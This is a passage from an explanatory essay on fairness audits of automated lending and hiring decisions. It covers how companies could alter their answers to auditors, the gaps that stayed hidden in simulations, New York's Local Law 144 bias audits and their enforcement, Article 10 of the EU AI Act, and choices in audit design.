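If the true answers have no gap, δ is 0 and the auditor has no chance of detecting the change. Suppose 45 of the men and 45 of the women should have got loans. The lender's ordinary decisions then contain errors in favour of men, so equalising the approvals moves its answers towards the truth and makes the lender look more accurate. Private answers of this kind therefore fail when the two groups deserve the same treatment, which is when a gap in approvals is hardest to excuse.

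If τ equals δ, the auditor would reject every set of answers without a gap, because each is at least δ away from the true answers. Detection is then certain, but so is a false alarm for any lender that really approves equal shares.

For the cases in between, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive a formula that depends on x = δ/τ and the number of records, n. The printed version has a sign error, and for n = 2 and x = 0.5 it gives a probability of 1.16. With the sign corrected, the probability of detection is

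1 − (1/W) × [ ∫ sinⁿθ dθ + x(1 − x²)^((n − 1)/2) ],

where the integral runs from 0 to arccos x, and W is the same integral from 0 to π/2. At x = 0.1, the probability is about 20% with 100 records and 98% with 1,000.

These encouraging figures may not hold in practice, because the formula assumes that the company's model is equally likely to be anywhere in H_a. When there are many records, nearly all the models in that set are close to the error threshold, and a slight change pushes them over it. A real company's model may be far enough below the threshold that the company could alter many answers without crossing it.

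### How much unfairness stayed hidden

The experiments used two datasets to measure the largest gap a company could hide without the auditor noticing. The first, ACSEmployment, came from US census data for Minnesota in 2018. Two simple models predicted whether a person had a job, and the researchers compared people recorded as "white alone" with everyone else. The second, CelebA, contains celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling". A small neural network predicted the labels, and the researchers compared men with women.

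Garcia Bourrée and colleagues produced the altered answers with four published methods for making models fairer. A company could apply these methods to its real model, but the simulated company applied them only to the auditor's records. It could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which was enough to conceal the model's whole gap in almost every case.

The researchers then varied the number of records from 100 to 5,000. For each task they trained several models and set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate one. This is strict, since an honest company with a slightly worse model would exceed it. For the "smiling" label, the gap that a company could hide shrank towards zero as the number of records grew. For another CelebA label and both employment models, a company could still hide some of the gap with 5,000 records. Altered answers stand out in the smiling task because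 it is easy and good models all have similar error rates. Predicting who has a job is harder, and even models with unaltered answers make so many mistakes that a few more are difficult to notice.

Decisions about loans and job applicants probably resemble the employment task more than the smiling one, because they are hard to predict very accurately. These were simulations with small models, and demographic parity is the easiest fairness measure to manipulate because it ignores whether the decisions are right. The exact figures may not carry over to a real lender, but an auditor shouldn't expect private answers alone to expose a lender that manipulates the audit.

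### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires audits of certain hiring tools and has rules about the data. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Enforcement began in July 2023. For each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*:

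impact ratio = category's selection rate / highest selection rate of any category.

If the lender's figures were hiring figures, the impact ratio for women would be 35/50 = 0.70 in ordinary use and 45/45 = 1 in the altered audit. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city sets no minimum. Guidance from its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

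The audit normally has to use historical data, which the rule defines as data from an employer's actual use of the tool. This is a good defence against altered responses, because an employer cannot change a decision an applicant has already received. But the employer can still influence which decisions the auditor sees, because DCWP lets employers limit the data to a region or period as long as the audit explains why.

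An employer may also rely on data pooled from several users of the same tool if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The pooled applicants need not have applied for similar jobs. Suppose an employer selects 50% of men and 30% of women from 500 applicants of each sex, a ratio of 0.60. The other employers in the pool have 9,500 applicants of each sex in total and select half of each group. The pooled ratio is 0.98, and the first employer can publish that figure.

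If there are too few historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any data that are not historical. The summary must explain why test data were used and where they came from. DCWP has not set a standard for statistical significance or requirements for test data, saying this leaves room for best practice to develop.

### How the New York rule worked

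For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits under the law that they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Three quarters of the reports were based on historical data and 16% on test data. For the rest, it was unclear which kind was used.

In some of the audits with test data, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every group about the same chance of a high score, so apart from chance variation, the impact ratios will be near 1 however biased the tool is. As with the lender's altered answers, the result is equally likely for a fair tool and an unfair one, but here nobody had to deceive the auditor.

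Audits of historical data had another problem, because 83% of all the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results by supposing that all x applicants with missing data belonged to one group:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x).

In the city's own worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants are of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check in the published audits might have been below 0.8. The share was 28% if the applicants with missing data resembled the others in race and sex. DCWP does not allow employers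 to infer the missing data.

Just over half of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Some of these low ratios may be due to chance, since the categories can be very small. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.79. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in that category, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

Published audits are also an unrepresentative sample of the tools in use. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties. Employers also have a financial reason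 to stay outside the law's scope, since a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost more than the fines for not having one. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion over whether the law applies to them may explain why nearly all the impact ratios it found were above 0.8.

Enforcement did little to correct any of this. The New York State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached DCWP. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so the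 law may work better in future.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

New York's rule starts from decisions a tool has already made, while Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. These systems include tools for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. Once the duties for such systems apply, the data must be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and have suitable statistical properties for the people it will be used on. As far as the purpose requires, the data must also take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting.

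This amounts to a legal duty to match the test distribution to the deployment distribution. It can apply before a system has any users, when New York's auditors would have to use other employers' data or construct their own. Randomly generated scores could hardly meet the standard, and neither could data pooled from unrelated jobs unless the provider intended the tool for all of them. But Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". A system may also be used in ways its provider did not intend, whereas New York's historical data record what actually happened to applicants.

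Representative data would not have helped the auditor of the lender either. Even if her 2,000 records had matched the lender's real applicants perfectly, the lender would still have recognised them and altered its answers. Article 10 regulates the provider's data but does not address whether an outside auditor gets the same answers as a user.

### Secret or published records

The case for secrecy is strongest before the audit, because a company that has the auditor's records and the right answers can prepare a response that passes every check. Publishing the records lets outsiders check them, which they cannot do with sealed benchmark questions.

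An auditor can get most of both benefits by publishing the method before the audit and the records afterwards, with personal details removed. Each audit then needs new records with known outcomes, which takes more work, but she would have to replace the old ones anyway because the company has seen them once it has answered them.

### Live decisions or constructed cases

A random sample of the company's past decisions is the most direct evidence about ordinary use. If the auditor chooses 2,000 decisions from last quarter's log, and the lender could not have known which ones she would pick, it can't have treated them differently. To show her no gap, it would have had to close the gap for everyone or falsify the log. She can check for falsification by asking some of the applicants what decision they received. She should also draw the sample herself, because a company that picks the records can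 make an unfair system look fair without altering any of them.

Live decisions do not show why a gap exists, because men and women may have applied with different incomes or for different amounts. With constructed cases, an auditor can send two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and she can also include as many applicants from small groups as she needs. But the cases have to look real, and they should arrive one at a time through the ordinary channel, because a company can prepare its answers more easily when it sees all the queries together.

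An auditor who can use the ordinary channel can also test directly for altered responses by sending similar records through both that channel and the audit. With 1,000 women in each set, the lender would approve about 45% of those it recognised as the auditor's and 35% of the others. The 95% margin of error for the difference is about 4.3 points, so the 10-point gap would be clear evidence that the lender treated the two sets differently. The auditor would not need to know who deserved a loan. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider access to a company's unaltered answers unrealistic in general, and fictitious loan applications may be illegal without a regulator's permission. Where the law allows it, this comparison gives stronger evidence than a check against known outcomes, because it still works when men and women deserve loans equally often.

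### One audit or several

A single audit can support a claim about the period it covers, but the company may change its model the next day. A careful company can keep the old answers for the audited records and change everything else, so a repeat audit needs new records to catch it.

The timing of the audit also matters. Suppose the lender treats men and women equally during one announced month and follows its usual practice in the other eleven. An audit of that month would find no gap, but a random sample from the whole year would show a gap of about 13.8 points if the number of applications is steady.

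New York's yearly audit requirement did not always produce new evidence. Gerchick and colleagues had found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could locate a 2024 successor for only 13, and some of those appeared to reuse data from the same period as the previous report. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call for continuous or adaptive audits. But each audit with constructed cases gives the company more examples of what the auditor's applications look like. Sampling past decisions avoids this, so it is better for frequent checks. The auditor can then save constructed cases for questions it can't answer from the log, such as whether an applicant's sex caused a rejection.
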